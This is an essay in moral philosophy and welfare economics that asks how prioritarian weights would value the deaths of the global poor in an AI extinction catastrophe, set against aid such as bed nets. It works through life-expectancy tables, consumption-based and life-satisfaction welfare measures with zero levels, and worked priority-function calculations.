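# How prioritarians value the deaths of the global poor in an AI catastrophe

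## The claim that an AI catastrophe would also kill the global poor

An AI catastrophe is an event that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible and that kills a large part of humanity. If it caused human extinction, the dead would include everyone in extreme poverty, which the World Bank has defined since June 2025 as living on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 purchasing-power dollars (dollars adjusted for local prices). Money that makes such a catastrophe less likely therefore also protects the poor, and we can compare that protection with what the same money would do for them as aid.

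The answer depends partly on empirical questions about how likely the catastrophe is, how much a given sum reduces the risk, and what it costs to save a life by other means. The rest is ethical. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it. On this view, the deaths of the poor may count for more than other deaths because the poor are worse off. But the poor may also lose less by dying, because their remaining years are likely to be fewer and harder. It is not obvious in advance which effect is larger.

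### The dispute

Much of the public argument concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give money where it does the most good. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis examined the roughly $840 million in 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the movement's dominant funder. Nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly to AI safety, while about $150 million went to global health and development. Davis's main objection is that the money now mostly supports a small and privileged circle of researchers and activists; he sees the movement's founding principles as less of a problem.

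Other critics object to the ideas behind the spending, especially longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) objects that it "diverts attention from current misery". Émile Torres, in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), wrote that someone who accepts the view and wants to do the most good will attend to people in the far future before people in extreme poverty today. Dave Karpf's *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* argues that a focus on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, gives people an excuse to ignore lesser ones such as wealth inequality. Atuire, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, worry that talk of doom is so marketable that it crowds out other voices.

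The critics had some reason to object. The forum post *Against longtermism* excerpts a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews describes a weekend among effective altruists at Google. He reports that people commonly answered his doubts by saying that even a tiny chance of lowering AI risk "still trumps global poverty", because 10^52 people might one day exist.

Defenders of AI safety work can reply to critics without appealing to people in the far future. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Scott Alexander (2022) pointed to forecasts of transformative AI within decades and told readers under fifty that AI with the wrong goals might kill "you and everyone you know". Gregory Lewis argued in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that the premature deaths of the 7.6 billion people then alive would be a vast harm, even on the view that creating additional happy people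 has no value. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports preventing AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear wars, so the case for preventing them does not depend on longtermism.

The version of this claim that focuses most directly on the poor is in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that anyone who cares about people in the Global South should try to influence how companies develop the most advanced AI systems. Five of its six reasons concern harms short of extinction: a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, entrenched authoritarianism, manipulation, and the subordination of local cultures. The sixth is that developers have no foolproof way to keep such systems acting on good values, which could lead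 to great loss of life, possibly up to human extinction. The charge that concern about AI risk neglects the global poor therefore cannot be quite right as a generalization, since some people raise that concern on their behalf.

### Why the reply does not settle the matter

Even if the defenders are right that extinction is a real possibility and that it would kill every poor person alive, a prioritarian cannot tell whether to fund AI safety or bed nets.

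Alexander reckons that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, and that charities of the kind recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would need about $30 million to save as many. This comparison counts lives without regard to who is saved. The people saved by bed nets are nearly all poor, and many are small children, whereas the 7,000 expected survivors of an averted apocalypse are a cross-section of humanity, most of them above the World Bank's poverty line. A prioritarian has to know how many of the 7,000 are poor and how much each poor person's death should count.

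The same difficulty affects another of his examples. He compares rescuing a billion people from poverty for certain with a one per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion, and assumes that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option prevents the equivalent of 100 million deaths in expectation, so someone who counts only the short term might be indifferent between them. Priority weights will generally break the tie, but it is hard to say at a glance which way, because the billion are all poor, but anyone who dies early is also badly off, whatever their income.

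Alexander doubts that anyone is asking for $30 million for such a small reduction in risk, and he thinks that much money could probably achieve far more. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Eli Lifland (2022) very roughly estimated that saving one present life costs $375 through work on AI risk and $4,500 through bed nets. A commenter under Lifland's post guessed that the returns to further donations are 10 to 100 times lower than those to the first billion dollars spent on existential risk. If that discount applied in full to the AI figure, the cost would be between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, and bed nets would be cheaper over most of that range.

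Davis is more pessimistic still. He reports a growing consensus that nobody has a technical route to safe AI, and he cites the AI developer Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at the opening of its public offering as evidence that the problem is no longer short of money. The valuation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company's market value is not a budget for safety. But William MacAskill, one of longtermism's founders, also expected more funding to make a difference. He replied to Alexander that any agreement between short-term and long-term donors on what to fund would be "a very fragile state of affairs" as more money flowed into the field.

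The research organisation Rethink Priorities asks us to imagine justifying to a desperately poor mother a shift of funds away from the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, when her child may die because of it. She could accept that extinction would kill her family too and still object that malaria is the nearer danger. Rethink Priorities makes this argument within contractualism, a theory on which an act is wrong when one cannot justify it to others. A prioritarian adds up gains and losses across people, which contractualists of this sort generally do not do, so the prioritarian's answer to the mother would be a total in which her situation carries extra weight.

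### Priority for the worse off

Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* is the best-known statement of prioritarianism, the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A benefit here is a gain in welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. Utilitarians simply add up welfare, so a unit counts the same whoever gets it. Unlike egalitarians, who object to the gap between people, prioritarians give a person weight based only on her own level of welfare, and would give her the same weight if nobody else existed.

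Matthew Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, uses a test to distinguish prioritarians from utilitarians. Suppose a better-off person loses some welfare and a worse-off person gains exactly that amount, so that the gap between them narrows and nobody else is affected. A utilitarian is indifferent because the total has not changed, but every prioritarian considers it an improvement. Adler also points out that a prioritarian's ranking does not depend on the welfare of people whom a choice leaves unaffected. All of this assumes that welfare can be compared between people, which is hard to do well, and Adler accepts that the method fails without such comparisons.

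Priority for the worse off is different from the diminishing value of money, though the two are easily confused. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption, an extra $100 gives a woman living on $1,000 a year about 48 times as much welfare as it gives a man living on $50,000. A utilitarian will favour her for that reason alone, without giving the worse off any extra weight. *Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich, 2021) uses two functions to keep the ideas separate. The first, u(c), is the welfare that a person with wealth c enjoys while alive. The second, g, which prioritarians apply in addition to u, gives the worse off extra weight.

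For deaths the distinction matters a good deal. A death is a loss of welfare and not of income, so the factor of 48 does not carry over to it. If anything the first function pulls the other way, because a year lived on very little may contain less welfare to lose. Nor can one borrow the weights from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. There the value of a reduction in risk depends on what the person at risk would pay for it, and as Hammitt and Treich show, that amount rises with wealth. (Regulators usually avoid the embarrassment by applying one figure to everybody in a country.)

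### Lifetime welfare and the priority function

Whether someone is worse off depends on the period considered, since a student may be poor this year and comfortable for the next fifty. Adler applies priority to whole lives, and the simplest way to do so is to add up a person's welfare over all the years she lives, which gives her lifetime welfare. To use invented figures, a poor woman who lives for 40 years at 0.5 units of welfare a year has a lifetime total of 20, and a rich man who lives for 75 years at 0.8 has a total of 60. A child of rich parents who lives for only five years at 0.8 has a total of 4, which makes the child the worst off of the three in lifetime terms. The worse off and the poor are therefore overlapping groups, but not the same group.

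The priority function g turns each person's lifetime welfare, w, into the number that goes into the social total. Adler requires that it always rise, so that more welfare is always better, and that it be strictly concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly. A standard choice is

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with g(w) = log w when γ = 1.

The number γ measures inequality aversion. At γ = 0, g(w) is w, and prioritarianism is the same as utilitarianism. The weight on a very small benefit to a person is the slope of g, which is w^(−γ). The woman's lifetime welfare is a third of the man's, so a very small benefit to her counts 3^γ times as much as the same benefit to him. It counts equally at γ = 0, three times as much at γ = 1, and nine times as much at γ = 2. For a benefit of one unit, the ratios are slightly lower.

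| γ | Rise in g when she goes from 20 to 21 | Rise in g when he goes from 60 to 61 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0488 | 0.0165 | 2.95 |
| 2 | 0.00238 | 0.00027 | 8.71 |

(Only the ratios mean anything across rows, since each γ puts g on a different scale.)

γ also determines how much waste a prioritarian would accept in a transfer of welfare. Suppose someone could take one unit of welfare from the man and give it to the woman, but part of it would be lost on the way. A utilitarian would reject the transfer if any were lost. A prioritarian would make it at γ = 1 if she received more than about 0.34 of the unit, and at γ = 2 if she received more than about 0.11. Choosing between these positions is an ethical judgement, as Adler says of the choice between such rules generally.

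The formula has a weakness that matters for very poor lives. It works only for positive welfare, and the weights depend on where one sets the zero level, at which a year of life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Adding 20 units to both totals gives the woman 40 and the man 80. At γ = 2, her weight falls from nine times his to four times his, though the gap in their welfare is unchanged.

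### What a death takes away

Applying any of this to a catastrophe requires a view of how bad death is for the person who dies. The usual view is the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in his 1970 essay *Death* and on which death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes away. Epicurus thought death was not bad for the dead, since they are not there to suffer it, but the deprivation account doesn't require them to suffer. A person's loss is the difference in lifetime welfare between the life she has if she dies now and the one she would otherwise have had. If the poor woman dies at 25 instead of 40, her total is 12.5 instead of 20, so she loses 7.5 units.

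The size of her loss depends heavily on the life she would have had without the catastrophe. If tuberculosis would have killed her at 27 anyway, she would have lost two years, or one unit. If her remaining years would have fallen below the zero level on balance, she would have lost nothing, by this reckoning.

The deprivation account also suggests whom to count. Holden Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* suggests that the value of preventing extinction might resemble that of saving 8 billion lives (the number of people alive), 80 billion (adding the next ten generations), or 625 quadrillion (one estimate of everyone who could ever be born). The larger figures include people who would never exist if extinction came. They would have no lives for death to cut short, so on the deprivation account they lose nothing. Many longtermists would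 reply that their absence is still a great loss, and they may be right, but it is not a loss to any of today's poor, and a count of what people lose by dying leaves it out. The count does include people born between now and the catastrophe. A girl born next year who died in it at the age of ten would count in full, but the children she might have had later would not.

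## How much welfare a poor person loses by dying

On the deprivation account, a person who dies loses the welfare of the years she would otherwise have lived. If her welfare would have stayed about level from year to year, the loss is a simple product:

loss = years remaining × welfare per year

A poor person might lose less by dying than a rich one because she has fewer years left, each year contains less welfare, or both. Demographers can estimate the years fairly well. Estimates of welfare per year are much less reliable, and an assumption that few readers would notice can change the comparison between rich and poor by a factor of nearly ten.

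### Years remaining

Life expectancy at birth in 2024 was 64.7 years in low-income countries and 80.4 in high-income ones, according to the World Bank's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for Low Income Countries* and the World Bank's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for High Income Countries*. The gap at birth overstates what adults stand to lose, since part of it comes from deaths in childhood. The UN's estimates for 2023 show how many more years people can expect at several ages, assuming that death rates stay as they are:

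| Age | Western Africa | Eastern Africa | Southern Asia | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 58.3 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 82.2 |
| 15 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| 65 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| 80 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 9.6 |

If a 15-year-old from Western Africa and one from Western Europe died in the same catastrophe, the West African would lose about a quarter fewer years of life. If both were 65, the West African would lose about two-fifths fewer.

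These are regional averages, and poor people tend to die sooner than their richer neighbours. In a simulation of the United States, Hammitt and Treich set the yearly risk of death at 1.5 times the national average for the poorest fifth of the population and 0.7 times for the richest fifth. The same multipliers may not hold in Niger or Mali, but a poor teenager there probably has fewer than 50.9 years left. However, the tables are based on current mortality, so they leave out any years the teenager could gain from better medicine in the coming decades.

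However, the people a catastrophe killed in poor countries would be younger on average than those it killed in rich ones, and young people have more years ahead of them. About 15 per cent of people in low-income countries are under five, according to MSF's *Data expressed as a percentage of the total population*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) accepts that the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor countries, which can exceed 25 years at birth, narrows considerably when one averages the remaining years of the people now alive. But he holds that it "does not close, let alone reverse".

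Bostrom cites two demographic papers for this but gives no calculation. A rough calculation suggests the opposite, at least for the regions at the two ends of the table. The median West African is about 18 and has about 48 years left, while the median Western European is about 44 and has about 40. Averaging over all ages narrows the gap, but West Africans still have more years left, roughly 45 compared with 41.

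Bostrom could still be right that poor people have fewer years to lose, even if people in poor regions do not. The poor of Western Africa die earlier than the average West African, and some of the world's worse-off people are pensioners in rich countries. Even so, it is doubtful that the global poor would lose fewer years in a catastrophe that kills everyone at once, and if they would, the difference is probably small. Any large difference in how much welfare they lose therefore has to come from welfare per year.

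### Welfare from consumption

Economists often estimate welfare from consumption, the value of what a person uses up in a year, including food she grows herself. The usual formula, and the one in Hammitt and Treich's simulation, is

u(c) = ln(c) − ln(s)

where c is yearly consumption and s is the consumption at which a year scores zero. Each doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to the score, whether it takes someone from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. Hammitt and Treich set s at $1,000, which they base on a World Bank estimate of subsistence income.

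This choice of zero does little harm in the United States, because all the income groups in Hammitt and Treich's simulation are well above $1,000. They find that between the ages of about 20 and 80, a utilitarian would value a small cut in the risk of death 2.5 to 3 times as highly for someone in the richest fifth as for someone in the poorest, although their incomes differ by a factor of roughly 8 to 13.

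If s, the consumption level that scores zero, is $1,000 a year, the global poor live very close to it. Someone at the extreme poverty line of $3 a day consumes $1,095 a year and scores ln(1,095) − ln(1,000), or 0.09. Someone on $30 a day scores 2.39, about 26 times as much. If s is $300 instead, the two score 1.29 and 3.60, and the ratio falls to 2.8.

| Consumption per day | s = $1,000 | s = $500 | s = $300 |
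|---|---|---|---|
| $1.95 (average among the extremely poor) | −0.34 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| $3 (the poverty line) | 0.09 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| $22 (world average) | 2.08 | 2.78 | 3.29 |
| $30 | 2.39 | 3.09 | 3.60 |
| Ratio of $30 to $3 | 26 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

The two averages in the table come from the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, published in November 2026.

The gap in score between the person on $3 and the person on $30 is 2.30 units in every column, and lowering s from $1,000 to $300 adds 1.20 to everybody's score. Economists who study taxes or growth can therefore ignore s, because it cancels out when they compare two incomes for a living person. But s does affect how much a person loses by dying, because death takes away the whole score.

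A 25-year-old in Western Africa living on $3 a day has about 43 years left, and a 25-year-old in Western Europe living on $30 a day has about 58. With the zero level s at $300, the West African loses 56 units of welfare by dying and the European loses 209, or 3.7 times as much. With s at $1,000, the losses are 4 and 139, a ratio of about 35. If we instead compare people at each region's median age, 18 in Western Africa and 44 in Western Europe, the ratios fall to 2.3 and 22. Changing the zero level therefore changes the ratio by a factor of more than nine, compared with about 1.6 for changing the ages.

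### Where to put the zero level

The word "subsistence" suggests the least that a person needs to stay alive. In that sense $1,000 a year is too high. The people whom the World Bank classes as extremely poor consume $1.95 a day on average, or about $712 a year, and they are alive and raising children. (The comparison is slightly worse than it looks. Hammitt and Treich use American incomes from 2016, when a dollar bought about 13 per cent more than in 2021. In 2021 dollars their threshold is about $1,130, which puts even a person exactly on the poverty line below zero.)

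In any case, the zero level depends on how good a life is for the person living it, not on whether they get enough calories to survive. A person might have enough to eat and be wretched, or go hungry in some months and still have a life well worth living.

The formula also leaves out everything that people do not buy, such as friendship, religion and the company of their children. Adding a constant to each person's score can correct for this, and is mathematically the same as lowering s. Lowering s from $1,000 to $300 gives everyone 1.20 extra units a year, as much as they would gain if their consumption more than tripled. That may seem too much, or too little to anyone who thinks that most of what makes life good is free, and data on consumption cannot settle which view is right.

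A more promising method is to ask how much consumption people would give up to live longer. If the formula is correct, an extra dollar is worth about 1/c units of welfare, so the money value of a year of life is c × ln(c/s). For someone on $1,095 a year, this comes to $99 when s is $1,000, or less than five weeks' consumption. When s is $300, it comes to $1,418, which is more than she consumes in a year. She could not pay that much at once, but the figure is a rate for small changes in risk, so she might pay $1.42 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of an extra year. It is hard to believe that a typical poor person would refuse to give up five weeks' consumption, spread over a lifetime, for an extra year of life.

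Some direct evidence comes from a 2019 study that GiveWell commissioned from the research organisation IDinsight, which interviewed people in poor households in Ghana and Kenya. IDinsight asked them what they would pay to lower their own risk of death, and had them choose between programmes that would save lives in their community and programmes that would hand out cash. Respondents placed more value on saving lives, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell's staff previously had. A sizeable minority chose the life-saving programme no matter how much cash the alternative offered.

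This evidence counts against setting the zero level just under the poverty line, since that would make another year at $3 a day worth very little to the person living it. It does not establish that s is $300, or any other figure. The questions were hypothetical, and people everywhere find small probabilities difficult. Someone who refuses to trade a neighbour's life for cash may also be acting out of duty to the neighbour, which is little evidence of how good she thinks life is. Still, the evidence favours a low zero level, which implies a smaller difference between the losses of rich and poor.

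### Life satisfaction

Another way to measure welfare is to ask people to rate their own lives. The Gallup World Poll asks respondents to imagine a ladder on which 0 is the worst possible life for them and 10 is the best, and to say where they stand. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2025, which averages three years of answers, Finland scored 7.7, Malawi 3.3, Sierra Leone 3.0 and Afghanistan 1.4.

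These answers take in health, family and safety as well as money, so they avoid one fault of the consumption formula. They do not avoid the problem of the zero. The bottom of the ladder is the worst life the respondent can imagine for herself, and a life could be bad for the person living it well before it gets there. We need a neutral point, and the ratio between countries again depends on it:

| Neutral point | Finland | Sierra Leone | Ratio |
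|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 | −2.0 | none |

Few researchers have used surveys to estimate the neutral point. Tessa Peasgood and colleagues put it at about 2 in a small British study. Answers from a small group of IDinsight's respondents put it below 1. One could also choose 5, the middle of the scale, but there is little reason to do so besides symmetry, and it would imply that the average life in many countries is not worth living.

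If the neutral point is between 0 and 2, a year in Finland contains about three to six times as much welfare as a year in Sierra Leone. The consumption formula gives broadly similar ratios when s is between $300 and $500. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both ranges are wide. The two comparisons also aren't quite the same, because the ladder scores are national averages and the poorest people in Sierra Leone presumably score below 3.0.

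It is also uncertain whether a 3 on the ladder means the same in Freetown as in Helsinki. People judge their lives against the lives they can imagine, and someone who has adapted to hardship may report more satisfaction than an outsider would expect. If so, the ladder understates the gap in welfare between rich and poor. It could equally overstate the gap if poor respondents now compare themselves with the rich people they see on their phones.

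### Lives that score below zero

With s at $1,000, the average person in extreme poverty scores −0.34 a year. If he is 25 and has 43 years left, then by the formula he gains about 15 units by dying. Preventing the catastrophe would therefore harm him, as would saving him from malaria with a bed net. Giving priority to the worse off makes this result worse, because it gives extra weight to the supposed benefit of his death. With a neutral point of 2 on the ladder, the average Afghan's death would also count as a gain.

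Most people will take this as proof that the measure is flawed. They are probably right, but it matters what they change in response.

One reply is that a low score in one year doesn't show that a person's whole life is bad. Afghanistan's score was about 4 in the early 2010s, and it may rise again. The man's income could also grow. If his consumption rose by 2 per cent a year, it would pass $1,000 after about 17 years, and the total welfare in his remaining life would be slightly above zero. Average consumption among the extremely poor has risen by only 10 per cent since 1990, according to the World Bank, and has fallen over the past decade. But this average covers only people who are extremely poor at the time, and those whose consumption grows enough leave the group, so it is weak evidence about any one member's prospects.

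One might instead count any year with a negative score as zero. The deaths of the poor would then no longer count as gains, but this is not much of an improvement, because a person whose years count as zero still loses nothing by dying, and giving him a bed net would have no value.

The better reply is that nearly all poor people try hard to stay alive, and IDinsight's respondents put a high value on survival. A critic can object that fear of death, religious belief or the needs of dependants would keep people going even if their lives were bad for them. That is true of some people, but the claim needs a good deal of support if it is about hundreds of millions, and a logarithmic welfare measure with a threshold chosen for another purpose doesn't provide it. If a welfare measure implies that most extremely poor people would be better off dead, and they plainly think otherwise, it is more reasonable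 to lower the zero level than to overrule their judgment.

Someone in severe pain that nobody can relieve may still have a life that is not worth living, whatever their income. But that judgement depends on the particular person's condition, and average consumption is very weak evidence for it.

### Counting every death the same

Given these difficulties, one might drop the calculation and count every death equally, but this will generally require adopting equal value as a separate principle. In *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) compare ordinary cost-benefit analysis with five utilitarian and prioritarian methods. One property they consider is "equal value of risk reduction", which means that a small fall in the chance of dying has the same social value whoever receives it. Only two of the six methods, both prioritarian, can satisfy this property,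 and only under restrictive assumptions.

Many people do want it, as the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) discovered in 1995. Economists led by David Pearce had drafted a chapter on the damage climate change would do. To include deaths in the same total as lost crops and flooded land, they used the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their own risk of death. That rate rises steeply with income, so the studies they drew on valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in the poorest countries at a tenth of that or less.

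The Global Commons Institute, a small campaigning group in London, organised protests against the figures, and India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, rejected the idea that the value of a life should vary with national income. In Geneva that July, governments failed to agree on a summary of the report. When they approved one in Montreal in October, they noted in it that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. The economists left their chapter unchanged, maintaining that the figures measured what people would pay for safety and had nothing to do with what people were worth.

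The economists were right about what the figures measured, but that was a reason not to use them this way. By the formula above, the money value of a year is c × ln(c/s), so multiplying consumption by ten multiplies the money value by ten, on top of any difference in welfare. With s at $300, a year at $30 a day is worth 28 times as much in money as a year at $3 a day, but only 2.8 times as much in welfare, so most of the gap that offended the critics reflects how little money the poor have.

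It is also unclear why the poor's willingness to pay should be the test when somebody else creates the danger. One could instead ask how much compensation they would accept for bearing the risk. Hammitt and Treich report that people in surveys demand roughly five times as much to forgo a reduction in risk as they would pay to obtain it, and that no finite sum may be enough to compensate someone for certain death. This objection applies to AI as it did to carbon emissions, since most of the companies building the most advanced systems are outside poor countries.

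Within countries, governments largely assign every life the same value. Adler and colleagues note that American officials declined to use a higher value for airline passengers, even though the passengers were richer than average and would have paid for the regulation themselves. A lower value for older people in air-pollution rules also drew an angry reaction. The convention isn't entirely consistent, because the same agencies often raise the value for future years, reasoning that people will be richer by then.

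GiveWell gives different weights to deaths at different ages, but it does not give a death less weight because the person was poor or lived in a country with a short life expectancy.

Using a single value for everyone's death causes little distortion when estimating the benefit of preventing extinction. Hammitt and Treich point out that a single value causes no problem when a policy reduces everyone's risk by the same amount, because the total benefit then depends on the average value, however much individual values differ. Lowering the probability of extinction this year reduces everyone's risk equally, whereas nearly all the people saved by aid are poor. If a poor person does lose less welfare by dying, a single value will therefore overstate what aid such as bed nets achieves but leave the figure for extinction about right.

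The usual justification for equal value is that a person's claim to be saved does not depend on how much welfare her life contains. A doctor with one dose and two patients, for example, should not consider which of them is richer. A more modest justification, which a prioritarian can accept, is that our estimates of welfare per year are so sensitive to the zero level that acting on them would disadvantage the poor based on a guess. Institutions that rank lives by their quality also have a bad record, and a rule that values lives equally is harder to abuse.

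However, if lives have equal value regardless of age as well as income, saving a man of 90 counts for as much as saving a woman of 20. GiveWell avoids this by varying its weights with age. The obvious reason to do so is that younger people generally have more years to lose, but a West African of 15 also has about 17 fewer years ahead of her than a Western European of the same age. It is hard to explain why years should count in comparisons between ages but not between countries, though it is understandable not to want to penalise people for living in a poor country.

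Combining equal value with a concern for how well people live creates a deeper problem. Suppose a woman on $3 a day will die tonight without treatment, and a separate programme could raise her consumption to $30 a day for the 40 years she would have left if treated. If we treat her first, we count one death averted and then 92 units of welfare from the programme (40 years at 2.30 each). If we enrol her in the programme first, it is worth nothing, because she is going to die tonight. The treatment that follows then counts only as one death averted, because under equal value we cannot count it for more now that she is richer. The outcome is the same in both cases, but the totals differ by 92 units.

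Prioritarians and utilitarians avoid this because they value a death by comparing whole lives with and without it. This method requires them to set a zero level and to accept that some deaths take away more welfare than others. A defender of equal value can refuse to add up gains in this way, or can treat equal value as a convention for public bodies rather than a full account of what people lose. The convention is easier to defend. Even someone who thinks a rich person loses three times as much welfare by dying as a poor person could accept it, if only because she doubts that anyone can measure the ratio well enough to distinguish three from thirty.

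## How priority weights change the value of that loss

If a poor person loses a third as much welfare by dying as a rich person of the same age, a utilitarian will count her death for a third as much. A prioritarian gives her loss extra weight, and whether this makes up for its smaller size depends on γ, the measure of inequality aversion in the priority function g. In the simplest case, the two effects cancel when γ is 1.

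### The threshold at γ = 1

Suppose a woman has the same welfare, u, in every year of her life. If she dies at age a, her lifetime welfare is ua, and if she lives to age L it is uL. For a prioritarian, the cost of her dying at a is the difference that the missing years make to g:

g(uL) − g(ua) = u^(1−γ) × [L^(1−γ) − a^(1−γ)] / (1−γ)

Her yearly welfare, u, appears only in u^(1−γ), and her ages appear only in the rest of the expression. When γ = 1, g is the logarithm and the loss is log(L/a), which does not depend on her yearly welfare.

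Her death counts k^(γ−1) times as much as that of a man of the same age who would live just as long but has k times her welfare in each year, because the age terms are the same for both of them. If he has three times her yearly welfare, her death counts for a third as much as his at γ = 0, for 0.58 as much at γ = 0.5, equally at γ = 1, and for three times as much at γ = 2. The size of the gap changes these ratios, but her death always counts for less than his when γ is below 1 and for more when γ is above 1. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, states that at γ = 1 the value of reducing someone's risk of death does not vary with income, provided that the people compared have the same age and the same risks, and that their yearly welfare always differs by the same proportion.

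The threshold is at γ = 1 because the weight on a small benefit is then inversely proportional to lifetime welfare, so equal percentage changes count equally. Someone who dies at 30 instead of 65 loses 54 per cent of the welfare her life would have contained, however good or bad her years are. The man loses three times as many units of welfare as the woman, but his total is also three times as large. With γ above 1, the same percentage loss counts for more for someone with a lower total.

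### Two thirty-year-olds

Poor people usually die sooner, so we must drop the assumption of equal lifespans. Suppose that a poor woman aged 30 has one unit of welfare a year and would die at 65, and that a better-off man aged 30 has three units a year and would die at 80. If both die now, she loses 35 units and he loses 150.

| γ | Cost of her death | Cost of his death | Hers as a share of his |
|---|---|---|---|
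| 0 | 35 | 150 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 5.17 | 12.01 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.773 | 0.981 | 0.79 |
| 1.2 | 0.363 | 0.362 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0179 | 0.0069 | 2.6 |

(As before, only the ratios can be compared from one row to the next.)

At γ = 1 the difference in yearly welfare no longer matters, but her death still counts for only 0.79 of his because she had fewer years left. This disadvantage shrinks as γ rises, because his additional years would have come at the end of a long life, when his total welfare was already high. Counting years alone, her death is worth 0.70 of his at γ = 0 and 0.86 at γ = 2. Because the disadvantage never disappears in this range, γ has to be about 1.2 before the two deaths count equally.

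The figure of 1.2 is specific to this pair of people. The deaths would count equally at a γ of about 1.1 if the man had ten times her yearly welfare, and at about 1.5 if he had only one and a half times as much. Using a simpler, single-period model, Hammitt and Treich similarly find that deaths of people with different wealth count equally only if the curvature of g exactly offsets the additional welfare that wealth brings. No single value of γ makes all deaths count equally regardless of the income and life expectancy of the person who dies.

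### The effect of a worse past

The poor woman's death can count for more than his only because her past was worse. Although prioritarians care about people with bleak futures, her bleak future makes her death count for less.

This example varies people's pasts and futures separately. A poor past is 30 years at one unit, and a good past is 30 years at three. A poor future is 35 more years at one unit, and a good future is 50 more years at three. The table shows the loss from each person's death, with the loss for a lifelong poor person set at 1.

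| Past | Future | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | Good | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Good | Good | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| Good | Poor | 1 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Among people with the same past, the one with the better future loses more at every γ. If the poor woman died tonight, her lifetime total would be 30 units, and the man's would be 90. Prioritarians give her extra weight because death would leave her with so little.

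Adler, Ferranna and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Fair innings?* (2021). Higher income in a past year lowers the social value of preventing someone's death now, while higher income in the present or a future year raises it. The proof holds for any increasing and strictly concave g, as long as g applies to the lifetime welfare people end up with and not to their expected welfare. Permanently higher income has both effects, so overall it can raise or lower the value of preventing the death.

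Some of the implications are awkward. At γ = 2, the death that counts most is that of someone who grew up poor and has just become comfortable. The death of a refugee who worked as a dentist until the war, and now lives in a camp on less than $3 a day, counts about a sixth as much as that of a neighbour who has always been poor. But the neighbour has never had the good years the dentist had, and it isn't absurd to think that this gives the neighbour a stronger claim to more life.

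Counting the people in extreme poverty on the day of a catastrophe therefore gives only a rough idea of who should get the additional weight. Many of them have probably been poor since birth, so for them it matters little whether the weight depends on present or past poverty. It matters more in countries that have grown quickly, where a middle-aged factory worker may have a decent income today after going hungry as a child.

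### Whole lives or moments

All of this assumes that priority applies to lifetime welfare. Some philosophers think it should apply instead to how well off people are at particular times. The choice matters a great deal for deaths, because the reversal never occurs on the second view.

Suppose g applies to each year separately, and a year in which someone is dead counts as zero. When the poor woman dies, the loss is then g(1) − g(0) for each year she would have lived. When the man dies, it is g(3) − g(0) for each year he would have lived. Since g always rises, his yearly loss is larger. Raising him from zero to three units includes raising him from zero to one, which is all she would have gained, and then adds more. In their earlier paper on mortality risk, Adler and colleagues prove the same result for a one-period model. If death counts as zero, ex post prioritarians value the wealthier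 person's survival more highly, whatever the shape of g.

Her past no longer affects the calculation. With the square root as g, each of her years counts for 0.58 of one of his, and her death counts for 0.40 of his because she also has fewer years left. A more sharply curved g brings the ratio for each year closer to 1 but never above it, so her death can never count for more than 0.70 of his. The standard function works here only when γ is below 1, because at 1 or above g(0) is minus infinity and every death is infinitely bad.

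Cases of pain show the appeal of the momentary view most clearly. A hospital has one dose of painkiller and two patients, one in agony and the other with a moderate headache. If the patient in agony has had a wonderful life and the other a miserable one, giving priority to people whose lives have gone worse as a whole could favour treating the headache. Most people would treat the patient in agony without considering how either patient's life had gone. The momentary view also draws support from the way psychological connections can weaken over time. A woman of 70 may remember little of what she wanted at 20 and care about none of it, so it is unclear why pleasures she had at 20 should reduce her claim to help now.

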